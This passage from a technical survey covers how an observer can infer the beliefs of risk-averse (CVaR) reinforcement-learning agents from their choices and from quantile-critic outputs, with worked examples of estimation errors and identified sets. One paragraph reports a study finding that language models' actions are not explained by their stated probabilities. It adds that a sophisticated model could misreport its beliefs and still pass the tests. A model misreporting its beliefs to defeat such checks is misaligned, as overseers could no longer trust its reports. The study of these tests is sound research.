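Gagne and Dayan's data could separate the risk level $\alpha$ from the temperature $\beta$, which choices between two penalty acts cannot do. For a normal distribution, CVaR is the mean minus 1.75 standard deviations at $\alpha=0.1$ and the mean minus 0.80 standard deviations at $\alpha=0.5$. Changing $\alpha$ therefore changes only the effect of the standard deviation, while changing $\beta$ also changes the effect of the mean. Since the mean and standard deviation varied separately over the trials, they could estimate both parameters, though not precisely. When they simulated participants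 with known values of $\alpha$ and fitted the model again, the true and estimated values had a rank correlation of 0.71.

### Why a CVaR agent gains nothing by randomising

An observer might suspect that a cautious robot crosses half the time in order to hedge. However, CVaR never rewards this. Let $F$ and $G$ be the return distributions of two actions, and let the agent pick the first with probability $\lambda$. Then

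$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\bigl(\lambda F+(1-\lambda)G\bigr)\le\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(F)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G).$$

The inequality follows from the threshold formula for static CVaR, $\max_b\{b-\mathbb{E}[\max(b-Z,0)]/\alpha\}$. For a fixed threshold $b$, the expression in braces is linear in the probabilities, so its value for the mixture is the weighted average of its values for the two actions. Each action's CVaR is maximised over its own threshold, but the mixture's CVaR is maximised over a single threshold shared by both actions, so it is at most the weighted average of their CVaRs. That average can't exceed the better action's CVaR, so randomising never gives a higher CVaR than choosing the better action.

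In the icy yard, with $\alpha=0.1$ and a crash probability of 0.025, the short route is worth 5 and the long route 6. If the robot tosses a fair coin, it returns −10 with probability 0.0125, 6 with probability 0.5 and 10 otherwise. The worst tenth consists of all the crashes and 0.0875 of the sixes, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}=\frac{0.0125\times(-10)+0.0875\times 6}{0.1}=4 .$$

Tossing the coin is worse than taking either route.

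Splitting the parcels has a different effect from choosing between the routes at random. If the robot could send half its parcels each way and the returns were halved, it would get 8 if the ice held and −2 if it gave way, which has a CVaR of 5.5. *Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions* (2022) draws the same distinction for variance. Combining two losses diversifies the risk, while throwing a die to choose between two distributions makes the result more variable.

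*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) gives the corresponding result for costs, including weighted mixtures of CVaRs, and notes that such properties help prove that risk-averse decision processes have optimal policies without randomisation. In *“Dice”-sion–Making Under Uncertainty* (2019), Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann show that randomising can be beneficial under some other risk measures, including those based on the mean and semi-deviation.

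They also prove that for any agent averse to ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about which probabilities are right, there is some decision problem in which a random choice beats every fixed one. Suppose a parcel is behind one of two doors and the agent refuses to assign probabilities to them. Whichever door it chooses, its chance of success could be zero, but choosing by a fair coin toss guarantees a chance of one half. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) likewise finds that randomising may help a planner under ambiguity, but generally not a planner who maximises expected welfare under a single belief.

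CVaR does not reward randomising in this way, although it is also a worst-case mean over a set of probabilities, because its reweighting can change the odds of the coin. In the example above, it gives a weight of 0.875 to the side of the coin that sends the robot the long way round, and the rest to crashes. In the parcel example, the worst case changes only the chance that the parcel is behind each door.

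Randomness can still be useful to an agent that can't tell where it is. Cifuentes describes an environment in which two positions look identical, but the agent must take action $a$ in one and $b$ in the other to reach its goal. A deterministic policy without memory never reaches the goal, while a policy that picks actions at random eventually does. A static CVaR agent that cannot see its running total may have a similar reason to randomise. But if a CVaR agent can see everything relevant to its decision, random choices are evidence of exploration, a softmax rule, sampling noise or a tie rather than hedging.

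### Recovering transition probabilities from a random policy

When an agent chooses at random, a single first action no longer shows which either-or goal it prefers. Cifuentes's extension of the theorem by Richens and colleagues therefore uses the probabilities of the first actions. As before, action $a$ begins the goal of at most $k$ successes in $N$ attempts, and action $b$ begins the goal of more than $k$. For each $k$, the observer compares the policy's probabilities of $a$ and $b$. The estimate $\hat p$ is the largest $k$ at which $b$ is at least as likely as $a$, divided by $N$.

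If the agent's failure rate $\delta$ (its shortfall from the best possible chance of success) is below one half, then

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{N}\,\ell}+\frac{2\ell}{3N}+\frac1N,\qquad \ell=\ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

The next table compares this limit with the one for deterministic agents, for $p=0.3$ and $N=100$.

| Failure rate $\delta$ | Maximum error, deterministic agent | Maximum error, random agent |
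|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.046 | 0.069 |
| 0.25 | 0.053 | 0.085 |
| 0.4 | 0.059 | 0.109 |
| 0.49 | 0.064 | 0.165 |

The condition on $\delta$ is necessary for these queries because an agent could choose between the two goals by tossing a coin each time. One of the goals must succeed, so if the agent pursues the chosen goal as well as possible, it succeeds half the time for every $k$. Its failure rate is then at most one half, but its choices give no information about $p$.

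A more reliable agent must favour the easier goal once the difference is large enough. Cifuentes shows that it must give that goal's first action a probability above one half when the goal's best chance of success exceeds $1/(2(1-\delta))$, which is 0.625 at $\delta=0.2$. In the example, the agent must favour "more than $k$" up to $k=27$ and "at most $k$" from $k=31$. The estimate therefore lies between 0.27 and 0.30, which is much tighter than the general limit of 0.081 for this failure rate.

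These results assume that the observer can read the policy's action probabilities. If she sees only actions, she has to estimate the probabilities from repeated observations, and near the switching point they may be very close to one half.

Most cautious agents also fail the condition on $\delta$, because a CVaR agent's failure rate on these queries can be one half or more when $\alpha$ is at most 1/3. But if such an agent breaks ties by coin toss, the observer can see where the ties begin and end, and use both ends to estimate $p$ and $\alpha$ as before.

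Cifuentes proves the same limit for agents that only partially observe their environment. Such an agent can pursue these goals by wandering at random after its first action, so only that action requires knowledge of $p$. He warns that the result might not hold if the agent also cared about how long it took, as most reinforcement-learning agents do.

### Beliefs that vary from one decision to the next

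In all these cases, the agent's belief stays fixed and something else makes its choices random. But the belief itself can vary when an agent keeps several critics, each with its own estimate of the ice, and draws one at random for each episode. The observer then wants to know the whole distribution of beliefs.

*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) describes the standard distinction in economics between two families of random choice models. In the first, which includes softmax, each option has a fixed value and the chooser adds a random error to it. In the second, the preferences themselves are random. IQN with shared levels fits the second family because each draw of levels produces a consistent ranking of all return distributions.

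In general, different distributions of preferences can produce the same choice frequencies. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) reviews the exceptions. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that the frequencies determine the distribution if every preference in it follows expected utility. Lin's version of the proof compares a fixed lottery with others that shift a little probability between prizes. How often the chooser chooses the fixed lottery shows how often a certain weighted sum of utilities falls below a threshold. The distributions of all such sums together determine the joint distribution of the utilities.

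Jay Lu extended this kind of result to subjective expected utility in 2016, so that choice frequencies can identify a distribution of beliefs, but *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (2021) says this works only in restrictive cases. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) covers choices that vary because of changes in beliefs, tastes, or both.

Lin proves that the distribution is still unique for disappointment aversion, a model that adds one parameter to expected utility for how much the chooser minds a result below expectations. For weighted expected utility, another close relative of expected utility, the distribution is unique with three prizes but not with four or more. All of Lin's models satisfy betweenness, which requires a random mixture of two options to rank between them. CVaR violates this condition, since tossing a coin between routes worth 5 and 6 was worth 4. Lin's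 theorems therefore do not settle whether the distribution is unique for CVaR agents.

A similar argument does work for rare events. Consider an act that loses $L_s$ in each of several states $s$ and nothing elsewhere. If the total probability of those states never exceeds $\alpha$, the act is worth $-\sum_s L_sP(s)/\alpha$. The agent prefers a sure loss of $c$ to this act exactly when $\sum_s L_sP(s)/\alpha > c$, so the frequency of that choice is how often the sum exceeds $c$. With enough combinations of losses, these frequencies determine the joint distribution of the caps on those states. They give no information about how the agent's probabilities for common states vary.

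This argument requires that only the belief varies. A softmax agent with $\beta=50$ and a fixed cap of 0.3 chooses between a unit penalty act and any sure loss with the same frequencies as a noiseless agent whose cap follows a logistic distribution with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.036. The observer can tell the two apart by offering two sure losses, because the agent whose beliefs vary always takes the smaller one. She can also double every return, provided that the agent learns the new returns as accurately as the old ones.

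| Source of randomness | Sure loss of 0.30 or 0.31 | Effect of doubling every return |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Takes the larger loss 5% of the time | None |
| Softmax, $\beta=50$ | Takes the larger loss 38% of the time | Log-odds double |
| Softmax with a habit | Depends on the last action | Only the part of the log-odds due to values doubles |
| IQN's sampled levels | Always takes the smaller loss | None |
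| Beliefs that vary | Always takes the smaller loss | None |

Neither test separates the last two sources. To tell them apart, the observer can repeat the same offer within an episode. An agent that draws a critic once per episode will give the same answer each time, whereas IQN draws new quantile levels at every decision and may change its answer.

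## Reading the learned return distribution and allowing for its errors

An observer who has the network's weights can learn how the agent estimates its returns without watching it make repeated choices. She can give the critic the input the delivery robot would receive at the depot door and read the output for each route.

### What the outputs describe

For QR-DQN, the observer computes an action's CVaR by averaging the lowest share $\alpha$ of its outputs. For IQN, she supplies evenly spaced quantile levels between 0 and $\alpha$ instead of random ones, which removes the sampling noise that affects the agent's own decisions. If the agent tracks its running total, she must supply that too. The result then holds only for that total because, as Ávila Pires and colleagues point out, the return can depend on the total even when the rewards don't.

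Because the quantiles describe returns under the agent's own later choices, they can understate a danger that the agent usually avoids. Suppose the ice is too thin on 10 percent of days, but on nine in ten of those days it creaks first and the robot turns back, for a return of 4. The critic's outputs for the short route then put a probability of 1 percent on a return of −10 and 9 percent on a return of 4. An observer who counts only the outputs at −10 will underestimate the chance of thin ice by a factor of ten.

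### Different models, same plans

Even a perfect critic is not enough to identify what the world is like. Kastner and colleagues study this problem for an agent that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. Earlier work had shown that an agent can maximise its mean return using any model that gives the correct mean return for every policy. Kastner and colleagues prove that such a model is guaranteed to be good enough only for objectives that are increasing functions of the mean, which excludes CVaR with $\alpha$ below 1.

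A model that matched every policy's whole return distribution, a property called distribution equivalence, would be enough for any risk measure. This is impractical because a distribution can have infinitely many degrees of freedom. A practical version matches only chosen statistics of the return, and this choice determines which risk measures the model can be used for. An agent can then plan well for its own objective even if its model is wrong about everything else.

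These three models of the short route all give it a CVaR of 5 at $\alpha=0.1$:

| Model | Crash (−10) | Ordinary delivery (10) | Delivery with a bonus (30) | Cause of crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.975 | 0 | Ice |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.5 | Ice |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.975 | 0 | Forklift |

A cautious robot chooses the same route under all three models. The critic's upper quantiles for this route would distinguish the second model from the others, but not the first from the third.

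### Too few quantiles

With 200 midpoint quantiles, the lowest level is 0.0025, so a disaster with a probability below that can leave every quantile unchanged, even if the critic learns them exactly. At $\alpha=0.01$, the critic's CVaR estimate is the average of its two lowest outputs. Suppose a disaster returns −100 and everything else returns 10. If the disaster has probability 0.002, the true CVaR is −12, but both outputs are 10. If it has probability 0.003, the true CVaR is −23, but one output is −100 and the average is −45. Increasing the probability by 0.001 therefore moves the estimate from 22 above the true CVaR to 22 below it.

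Advice on how many quantiles to use is often about estimating the mean. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) finds that 16 quantiles estimate mean returns about as well as 128, and suggests that tens are generally enough. But with 16 quantiles, the lowest quantile level is about 0.03.

### Bias from bootstrapped targets

A critic's training targets include its own estimates for the next environment state (bootstrapping), so rounding errors at one step carry over to the step before.

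Suppose the robot must cross ten patches of ice, each of which gives way with probability 0.002. A crash gives a return of −10 and a completed crossing gives 10, with no discounting. Before the last patch, the chance of a crash is below 0.0025, the lowest quantile level, so all 200 outputs settle at 10. Before the ninth patch, the targets combine a 0.002 chance of an immediate crash with those outputs, which include no crash, so all 200 settle at 10 again. The same happens at every earlier patch. The true chance of a crash from the start is about 0.02, so four of the 200 exact quantiles would be −10, but all of the critic's outputs are 10.

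If each patch gives way with probability 0.003, the critic gains one output at −10 at every patch. It ends with ten such outputs, which together represent a crash probability of 0.05, although the true probability is about 0.03.

More training does not remove this error. Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023) prove in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* that the tabular version of the algorithm converges to the fixed points of this kind of step-by-step calculation. There can be more than one fixed point, and they can differ from the true quantiles, so the training error may be small while the estimates are wrong. Rawat gives a case where the Bellman error is zero, meaning that the estimates satisfy their own recursion exactly, but the error in value is large.

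Choosing the action with the highest estimate adds another bias, because an estimate can be highest by chance error. If two actions have the same true CVaR and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the higher estimate is too high by 0.56 on average. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) notes that in a distributional critic this overestimation affects whole regions of the return distribution as well as the mean. Its remedy is to train two critics and use the whole distribution from the one with the lower mean. That can make the estimates too low, and an observer may then mistake the correction for pessimism.

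### The Huber loss

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula for the smoothed loss that the full QR-DQN agent uses. In the notation used here, it is

$$\rho_\tau^\kappa(u)=\bigl|\tau-\mathbb{1}[u<0]\bigr|\,\frac{\mathcal{L}_\kappa(u)}{\kappa},\qquad
\mathcal{L}_\kappa(u)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12u^2 & |u|\le\kappa\\ \kappa\left(|u|-\tfrac12\kappa\right) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

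The function $\mathcal{L}_\kappa$ is the Huber loss. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* explains that its squared part avoids constant gradients near zero. However, for errors smaller than $\kappa$, the gradient then depends on the error's size as well as its sign, so the estimates that minimise the loss are no longer exact quantiles.

For a unit penalty act on an event of probability 0.03, with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\kappa=1$, exact quantiles would put six of the lowest twenty outputs at −1 and give a CVaR of −0.3. Under the Huber loss, the outputs rise gradually from −0.93 at the lowest level to −0.22 at the twentieth. Their average is −0.44, so an observer who multiplies the penalty's apparent size by $\alpha$ gets a probability of 0.044. If the penalty is 10, most errors are larger than $\kappa$ and the bias in the inferred probability is much smaller. The CVaR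 is then about −3.2 instead of −3, which gives a probability of 0.032.

### Crossing quantiles

An ordinary QR-DQN network does not constrain its outputs to be in order, so the output for level 0.1025 can be lower than the output for level 0.0975. Such outputs cannot all be quantiles of one distribution. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how quantile estimates behave with finite data, and other researchers have developed non-crossing quantile regression to keep outputs ordered.

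An observer who sorts the outputs may compute a different value from the agent, which may not sort them. Suppose that, in order of level, the first output is −10, the next nineteen are 10 and the twenty-first is −10. An agent that averages the first twenty outputs at $\alpha=0.1$ gets 9, while an observer who sorts them first gets 8. The observer needs the unsorted value to predict this agent's action and the sorted value to describe a proper distribution.

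Groom, Darvariu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, show what can happen when low levels no longer correspond to low returns. Their critic learns to move points from a simple starting distribution to the distribution of returns. In one version, they sort both sets of samples during training, so that low starting points lead to low returns. In the other, they pair the samples at random. On a machine-replacement task at $\alpha=0.1$, the sorted version achieved a CVaR of −18.55, close to IQN's −18.50. The unsorted version achieved −20.08 and learned a policy that ignores risk, because the returns it averaged from low starting points were not specifically its lowest returns.

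### Scarce tail samples and similar states

The critic has little data on rare outcomes. If a disaster has a probability of 0.0025 on each crossing, the robot has an 8 percent chance of never meeting one in 1,000 crossings. A cautious robot may also stop crossing after a few bad experiences and so collect no evidence that would correct its estimate.

Adding quantiles doesn't add data, and *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it pushes the outermost levels closer to 0 and 1, where a low density of returns can amplify errors. For a normally distributed return and 1,000 independent samples, the standard error at level 0.0025 is about 0.20 standard deviations, five times the error at the median. The paper finds that this need not reduce the average accuracy of the whole distribution, as long as the accuracy measure doesn't weight the largest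 errors too heavily. But a CVaR agent with a small $\alpha$ depends on those outer quantiles.

Finally, a network uses the same weights for all environment states and may treat similar states as the same. Suppose the ice gives way with probability 0.01 at one door and 0.04 at another, but the network can't distinguish the doors and trained equally on both. It will learn a probability of 0.025 for each. At $\alpha=0.1$, a robot with correct estimates would cross at the first door, where the short route is worth 8 and the detour 6. A robot using this network values the short route at 5 at both doors, so it always takes the detour.

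### How large the errors are in trained agents

An observer can measure these errors by restoring the simulator to one state many times, forcing an action and letting the agent continue. Groom and colleagues stress that the returns must come from the policy the critic evaluates, so they froze one policy and trained every critic on it. They then compared the critics' outputs with 200 simulated returns for each of 1,578 state-action pairs in a robotic manipulation task. Typical errors, measured as a root-mean-square distance between quantiles, were 16.7 for IQN and 12.2 for C51, an older critic that assigns probabilities to fixed return values.

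A comparison in *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how two kinds of error can combine. On the simulated robot HalfCheetah, IQN's mean return was 74 too low and its spread was about twice the true spread. The range that should have contained 80 percent of returns contained 5 percent. After the researchers removed the error in the mean, it contained 97 percent. The mean was too low because the training targets use the lower of two critics' estimates. An observer who read these outputs as beliefs would conclude that the agent believed its returns to be lower and more uncertain than they were. *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes how accumulated bias in IQN's quantile values can distort the shape of the whole distribution.

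Choices depend most on whether the critic correctly identifies which action is riskier. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, tested this with QR-DQN, C51 and IQN on three small Atari-style games. For the two actions with the highest means, he computed the average gap between matching quantiles and subtracted the gap between the means. The result is positive only if each action has the higher return at some quantiles, so a cautious agent and a risk-neutral one might choose differently. He then ran 2,000 simulations of each action to check whether the trade-off was real.

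In the 2 percent of states with the largest apparent trade-offs, the simulations refuted between 40 and 95 percent of those trade-offs, depending on the game and the critic. They confirmed none in the 1,617 states tested. When Prasad shuffled QR-DQN's apparent trade-offs among the states, the refutation rate was 81 percent, up from 79 percent. The critic's largest apparent trade-offs were therefore no more reliable than randomly placed ones. In some Breakout states, the ball was already lost and every simulation gave the same return, but the critic output wide distributions.

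The effect on decisions varied. The next table gives results for QR-DQN at $\alpha=0.1$ in flagged states where the simulations showed a clear difference in CVaR.

| Game | Critic's CVaR picks the safer action | Critic's mean picks the safer action |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 81% | 44% |
| Seaquest | 34% | 63% |
| Asterix | 52% | 48% |

Prasad also built a corridor in which the agent could take a sure reward or a gamble with the same mean, and could see the size of each gamble. In the corridor, the method confirmed 97 percent of the trade-offs, and the critic's CVaR picked the safer action at least 99 percent of the time. Quantile critics can therefore learn risks correctly when the risks are visible and follow immediately from the action. The game results mainly measure false alarms, because the games contained few real trade-offs, and they come from a single-author preprint. Even so, they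 are reason not to trust a critic's estimate of the tail without checking it in the states that matter.

Common fixes did little to lower the refutation rate. Averaging five critics lowered it only to between 57 and 98 percent, and training the agent to maximise CVaR at $\alpha=0.25$ left it between 88 and 98 percent. Rescaling the outputs lowered it only by shrinking the apparent trade-offs until they were no longer useful for prediction.

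Prasad's first attempt went wrong because copying the simulator also copied its random-number generator, so every simulation repeated the same future. An observer needs to give each copy a new random seed.

### From an error in value to an error in belief

Take two penalty acts that each cost $L$, on events $A$ and $B$ that are both rarer than $\alpha$. Their correct values differ by $L\,|P(A)-P(B)|/\alpha$. If each learned value may be wrong by as much as $e$, the errors can reverse any difference smaller than $2e$. The agent's choice is therefore sure to reflect the order of the probabilities only if

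$$|P(A)-P(B)|>\frac{2e\alpha}{L}.$$

With $e=0.5$, $\alpha=0.1$ and $L=10$, the limit is 0.01. If the agent chooses between penalties on events of probability 0.030 and 0.035, we therefore can't tell which event it would consider rarer without the critic's errors. If one option is a sure loss that the critic values exactly, only one error remains and the limit is 0.005. Halving the search interval further cannot locate the switching point more precisely than this, however consistently the agent answers.

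A larger penalty helps only if $e$ grows more slowly than $L$. If $L$ is no more than $2e$, the limit is at least $\alpha$ and we can't use the choice to order the probabilities of any two rare events. With an error of 74, like IQN's on HalfCheetah, penalties of up to 148 would be too small, unless both actions shared the error. Shared errors cancel in a comparison, so $e$ should measure only the part of the error that differs between actions.

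Lowering $\alpha$ usually increases $e$, which offsets at least some of the apparent benefit. If the error comes from having only $n$ samples, its standard size is about $L\sqrt{P(A)/n}/\alpha$. Putting this into the formula gives $2\sqrt{P(A)/n}$, which doesn't depend on $L$ or $\alpha$. With $P(A) = 0.03$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the result is about 0.011, and only more experience will reduce it.

### Is the error part of the belief?

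Suppose the robot's experience supports a crash probability of 0.015, but an error in the critic makes the short route look as bad as it would at 0.025, so the robot takes the detour. It may have a mistaken belief about the crash probability, or it may have the correct belief and fail to act on it.

The argument for attributing a mistaken belief to the robot is that its action rule uses only these outputs, and the robot would cross if they were corrected. If no other part of the robot affects the choice, a more accurate estimate elsewhere in the network doesn't affect what it does. The right number for predicting its route from this door is 0.025.

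The case that an agent failed to act on its belief is strongest when the error affects only one output. Suppose the observer tests the robot at five doors to the same yard, and four give probabilities close to 0.015 while the fifth gives 0.025. A single belief about the ice should affect all five choices, so the odd result looks more like noise in the critic's output for one door, especially if a quantity in one of the network's layers tracks the correct probability at every door. Prasad found local errors of this kind. When he retrained the same agent from different random seeds, the new critics typically reproduced a large apparent trade-off at only 3.8 percent of its original size.

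An observer can settle this by checking where the error appears. If it appears wherever the robot's return depends on the ice, including under new penalties, she should count it as part of the belief and use it for predictions elsewhere. If it appears at only one door, she should use it only to predict the choice at that door.

### Testing whether the agent acts on the belief

If a probability read from an agent is the belief it acts on, its actions should carry no further information about the outcome once that probability is given. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, turn this into a test for language models. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a condition, then ask it in a separate conversation to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. In symbols, the action $a$ and the true condition $\theta$ should satisfy

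$$a\perp\theta\mid p ,$$

meaning that they are independent among cases with the same stated probability $p$. If the model diagnoses sick patients more often than healthy ones at the same $p$, it has used information that $p$ leaves out. The test requires no assumption about how the model values each outcome.

They applied it to four medical tasks and four model set-ups: GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All 16 combinations failed, by varying amounts. Knowing the action as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the condition by about 15 percent on average for Llama, and by 5 to 6 percent for each of the others. A second test checked whether choices shift consistently towards the appropriate actions as the stated probability rises. Nine combinations clearly passed, and one clearly failed.

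Passing these tests doesn't prove that a model holds the belief. A model that stated random probabilities and chose random actions would pass the independence test, and a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and pass both tests.

When the robot has a critic, the observer reads the probability from the network instead of asking for it. If she reads every output that the action rule uses, the independence test is trivial, because those outputs determine the action apart from random noise. The test becomes useful when she reduces the outputs to one number, such as the share near −10, and treats it as the robot's belief about the ice.

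Suppose this number is 0.025 on 1,000 mornings. The robot crosses on 500 of them and takes the detour on the rest. The ice gives way on 5 of the mornings when the robot crosses, and would have given way on 20 of the others. The reading is correct on average, since 25 failures in 1,000 is 2.5 percent. But the robot's actions separate mornings with a 1 percent risk from mornings with a 4 percent risk, so it must be using information that the reading lacks. Some of that information may be in outputs that the Huber loss has moved away from −10.

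The outcome in this test must be an event that the robot's route cannot affect, which rules out the return itself. The observer also needs to know whether the ice would have held on mornings when the robot stayed off it, which usually requires a simulator. She should also keep the detour the same every morning, because if snow blocks it on days when the ice is thick, the robot's choice will be related to the ice even if it knows nothing about the ice beyond $p$.

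The independence test does not depend on expected utility, so it still applies to a CVaR agent whose choice depends only on the belief and unrelated noise. The second test needs a change. At $\alpha=0.1$, the robot should cross less often, or at least no more often, as $p$ rises to 0.1, but any further rise should not affect how often it crosses.

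## Finding the beliefs consistent with a finite record of choices

An observer who can't read the critic must infer the agent's beliefs from its choices, and usually sees only a few. Suppose the delivery robot accepts a certain loss of 2 to avoid a risk of losing 10, but refuses a certain loss of 5 to avoid the same risk. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the loss of 10, and let $\alpha$ be 0.1. When $p$ is at most $\alpha$, the robot values the risk at $-10p/0.1=-100p$. It accepts the loss of 2 only if $-2\ge-100p$, so $p$ is at least 0.02. It refuses the loss of 5 only if $-100p\ge-5$, so $p$ is at most 0.05. Every probability from 0.02 to 0.05 is consistent with both choices.

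### The identified set

In general, suppose the observer has seen the agent choose act $f_k$ over act $g_k$ on occasions $k=1,\dots,K$. The identified set contains every belief that could have produced all of these choices:

$$\left\{P:\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(f_k;P)\ \ge\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(g_k;P)\ \text{ for every }k\right\}.$$

The inequality allows for equality because an agent that is indifferent still has to choose something.

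If the observer doesn't know $\alpha$, the set contains pairs of a belief and a risk level. Suppose she knows only that $\alpha$ is between 0.05 and 0.2, and the robot's two choices imply that $p/\alpha$ is between 0.2 and 0.5. Then $p$ could be anything from 0.01 to 0.10. She should keep the pairs, not just the two ranges, because $p=0.10$ is possible only if $\alpha=0.2$. A robot with $p=0.10$ and $\alpha=0.05$, for example, would have paid 5.

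### Why the set can fall into pieces

For an agent that maximises its mean return, each choice of $f_k$ over $g_k$ gives the inequality $\sum_s P(s)\,(f_k(s)-g_k(s))\ge 0$. The beliefs $P$ that satisfy it lie on one side of a hyperplane, or on the hyperplane itself. However many choices are recorded, the set of beliefs that fit them all is convex, so if two beliefs fit the record, every weighted average of them does too.

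CVaR doesn't have this property. Its threshold formula, $\max_b\{b-\mathbb{E}[\max(b-Z,0)]/\alpha\}$, is a maximum of linear functions of the probabilities, so CVaR is convex in the belief. Each choice therefore depends on which of two convex functions of the belief is larger, and the boundary where they are equal can bend either way.

For example, suppose that either the ice may give way or a gate may be locked, but not both. On its usual route the robot loses 10 if either happens. It could instead pay 1 for a route that avoids the gate but loses a further 15 if the ice gives way, or pay 1 for a route that avoids the ice but loses a further 15 if the gate is locked. With $\alpha=0.1$, the robot turns down both alternatives. If the two dangers are equally likely, the routes have these values:

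| Probability of each danger | Usual route | Either alternative | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −2 | −2.5 | Usual route |
| 0.04 | −8 | −7 | An alternative |
| 0.07 | −10 | −11.5 | Usual route |

The first and third beliefs fit the record, but their average, the second belief, does not. Once the two dangers have a total probability of 0.1, they fill the whole tail, so the usual route can't get any worse, while the alternatives still can because each has only one danger.

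If $x$ is the probability that the ice gives way and $y$ is the probability that the gate is locked, the identified set has two separate pieces. In one, $y\le 0.01+x/2$ and $x\le 0.01+y/2$, so neither probability is above 0.02. In the other, both are at least 0.06. Reporting only that $x$ lies between 0 and 0.94 would hide the gap between 0.02 and 0.06. For a robot that maximises its mean return, the same two choices leave one convex region, in which neither probability is above 0.2.

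### Computing the set

An exact method uses the fact that the best threshold $b$ for an act is always one of the act's own outcomes. The agent could have chosen $f$ over $g$ if, at one of $f$'s thresholds, $f$'s value is at least as high as $g$'s value at every threshold. Once the observer fixes the threshold for $f$, these conditions are linear. In the example, the usual route has two outcomes, −10 and 0, so the two choices give four linear problems. Using the threshold 0 in both choices gives the first piece, using −10 in both gives the second, and the mixed combinations add no new beliefs.

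The number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty choices of acts with three outcomes each give $3^{20}$ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. A mixed-integer solver treats each threshold as a yes-or-no variable and can usually rule out large groups of combinations without solving each one.

The problem is no harder when $\alpha$ is unknown. If we set $r(s)=P(s)/\alpha$, the value at a threshold $b$ is $b-\sum_s r(s)\max(b-f(s),0)$, which is linear in $r$, and the limits on $\alpha$ become limits on $\sum_s r(s)=1/\alpha$.

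When there are few states of the world, the observer can check every belief on a grid. With steps of 0.01, the grid has 5,151 beliefs for three states but about 97 million for six. Steps of 0.01 are also too coarse for rare events, since only five of these grid points fall in the first piece above.

Random sampling works better with many states but can miss small pieces. If the observer draws beliefs uniformly, each draw has a 1 in 2,500 chance of landing in the first piece, so 1,000 draws have a 67 percent chance of missing it. A search that moves from one fitting belief to a neighbouring one will never cross the gap between pieces.

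An observer can instead compute an outer bound, a larger set that contains every belief consistent with the record and is easier to compute than the exact set. When the agent chooses a sure return over a risky act, the beliefs consistent with that choice form a convex set, so the observer can compute an outer bound from those choices alone. If every belief in the outer bound gives the same answer to her question, she doesn't need the exact set.

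### Testing whether any belief fits

Economists study finite records of choices in revealed-preference theory. They often ask whether any belief could explain a record when the chooser's utility function is also unknown. Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, answer this for a risk-averse or risk-neutral expected-utility maximiser who repeatedly buys assets that each pay out in one state of the world.

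Suppose that on Monday an asset that pays if it rains costs twice as much as one that pays if it stays dry, and a buyer still buys more of the rain asset. If her utility function is concave, an extra unit of money is worth no more to her in the state where she already has more, so she must consider rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. On Tuesday the prices are reversed and she buys more of the dry asset, so she must consider dry weather at least twice as likely as rain, and no single belief fits both days. Echenique and Saito's general test is to multiply price ratios along longer chains of purchases, arranged so that the unknown probabilities cancel. A record fits some belief and some concave utility function exactly when no such product exceeds 1, and an efficient algorithm can check this.

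Passing the test doesn't show that a buyer maximises expected utility. A CVaR agent with $\alpha=0.1$ that gives each state a probability of at least 0.1 considers only its worst outcome, so it buys equal amounts of both assets at any prices and can never violate the condition. Echenique and Saito find that their test sometimes cannot distinguish expected utility from maxmin expected utility, which takes the worst case over a set of probabilities.

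In *Revealed Preferences over Risk and Uncertainty*, Polisson, Quah and Renou (2020) test a wider range of decision rules without assuming that the buyer avoids risk. A choice from a budget is a comparison with infinitely many affordable alternatives, but they prove that it's enough to check alternatives built from zero and the amounts the buyer chose. If the probabilities are known, each comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown utilities. If they aren't, the inequalities contain products of probabilities and utilities. With two states, Polisson and colleagues avoid these products by trying each probability from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, which takes at most 99 linear tests.

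They take a similar approach to rank-dependent utility, in which a state's weight depends on how its outcome ranks. With two states, the unknowns are the weights that each state receives when it has the worse outcome. For a CVaR agent, these weights are the probability caps. An observer who has a record of choices between pairs of acts, but doesn't know how the agent values their outcomes, can therefore search over a grid of caps and solve a linear problem for the outcome values at each grid point.

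### When more choices recover the preference

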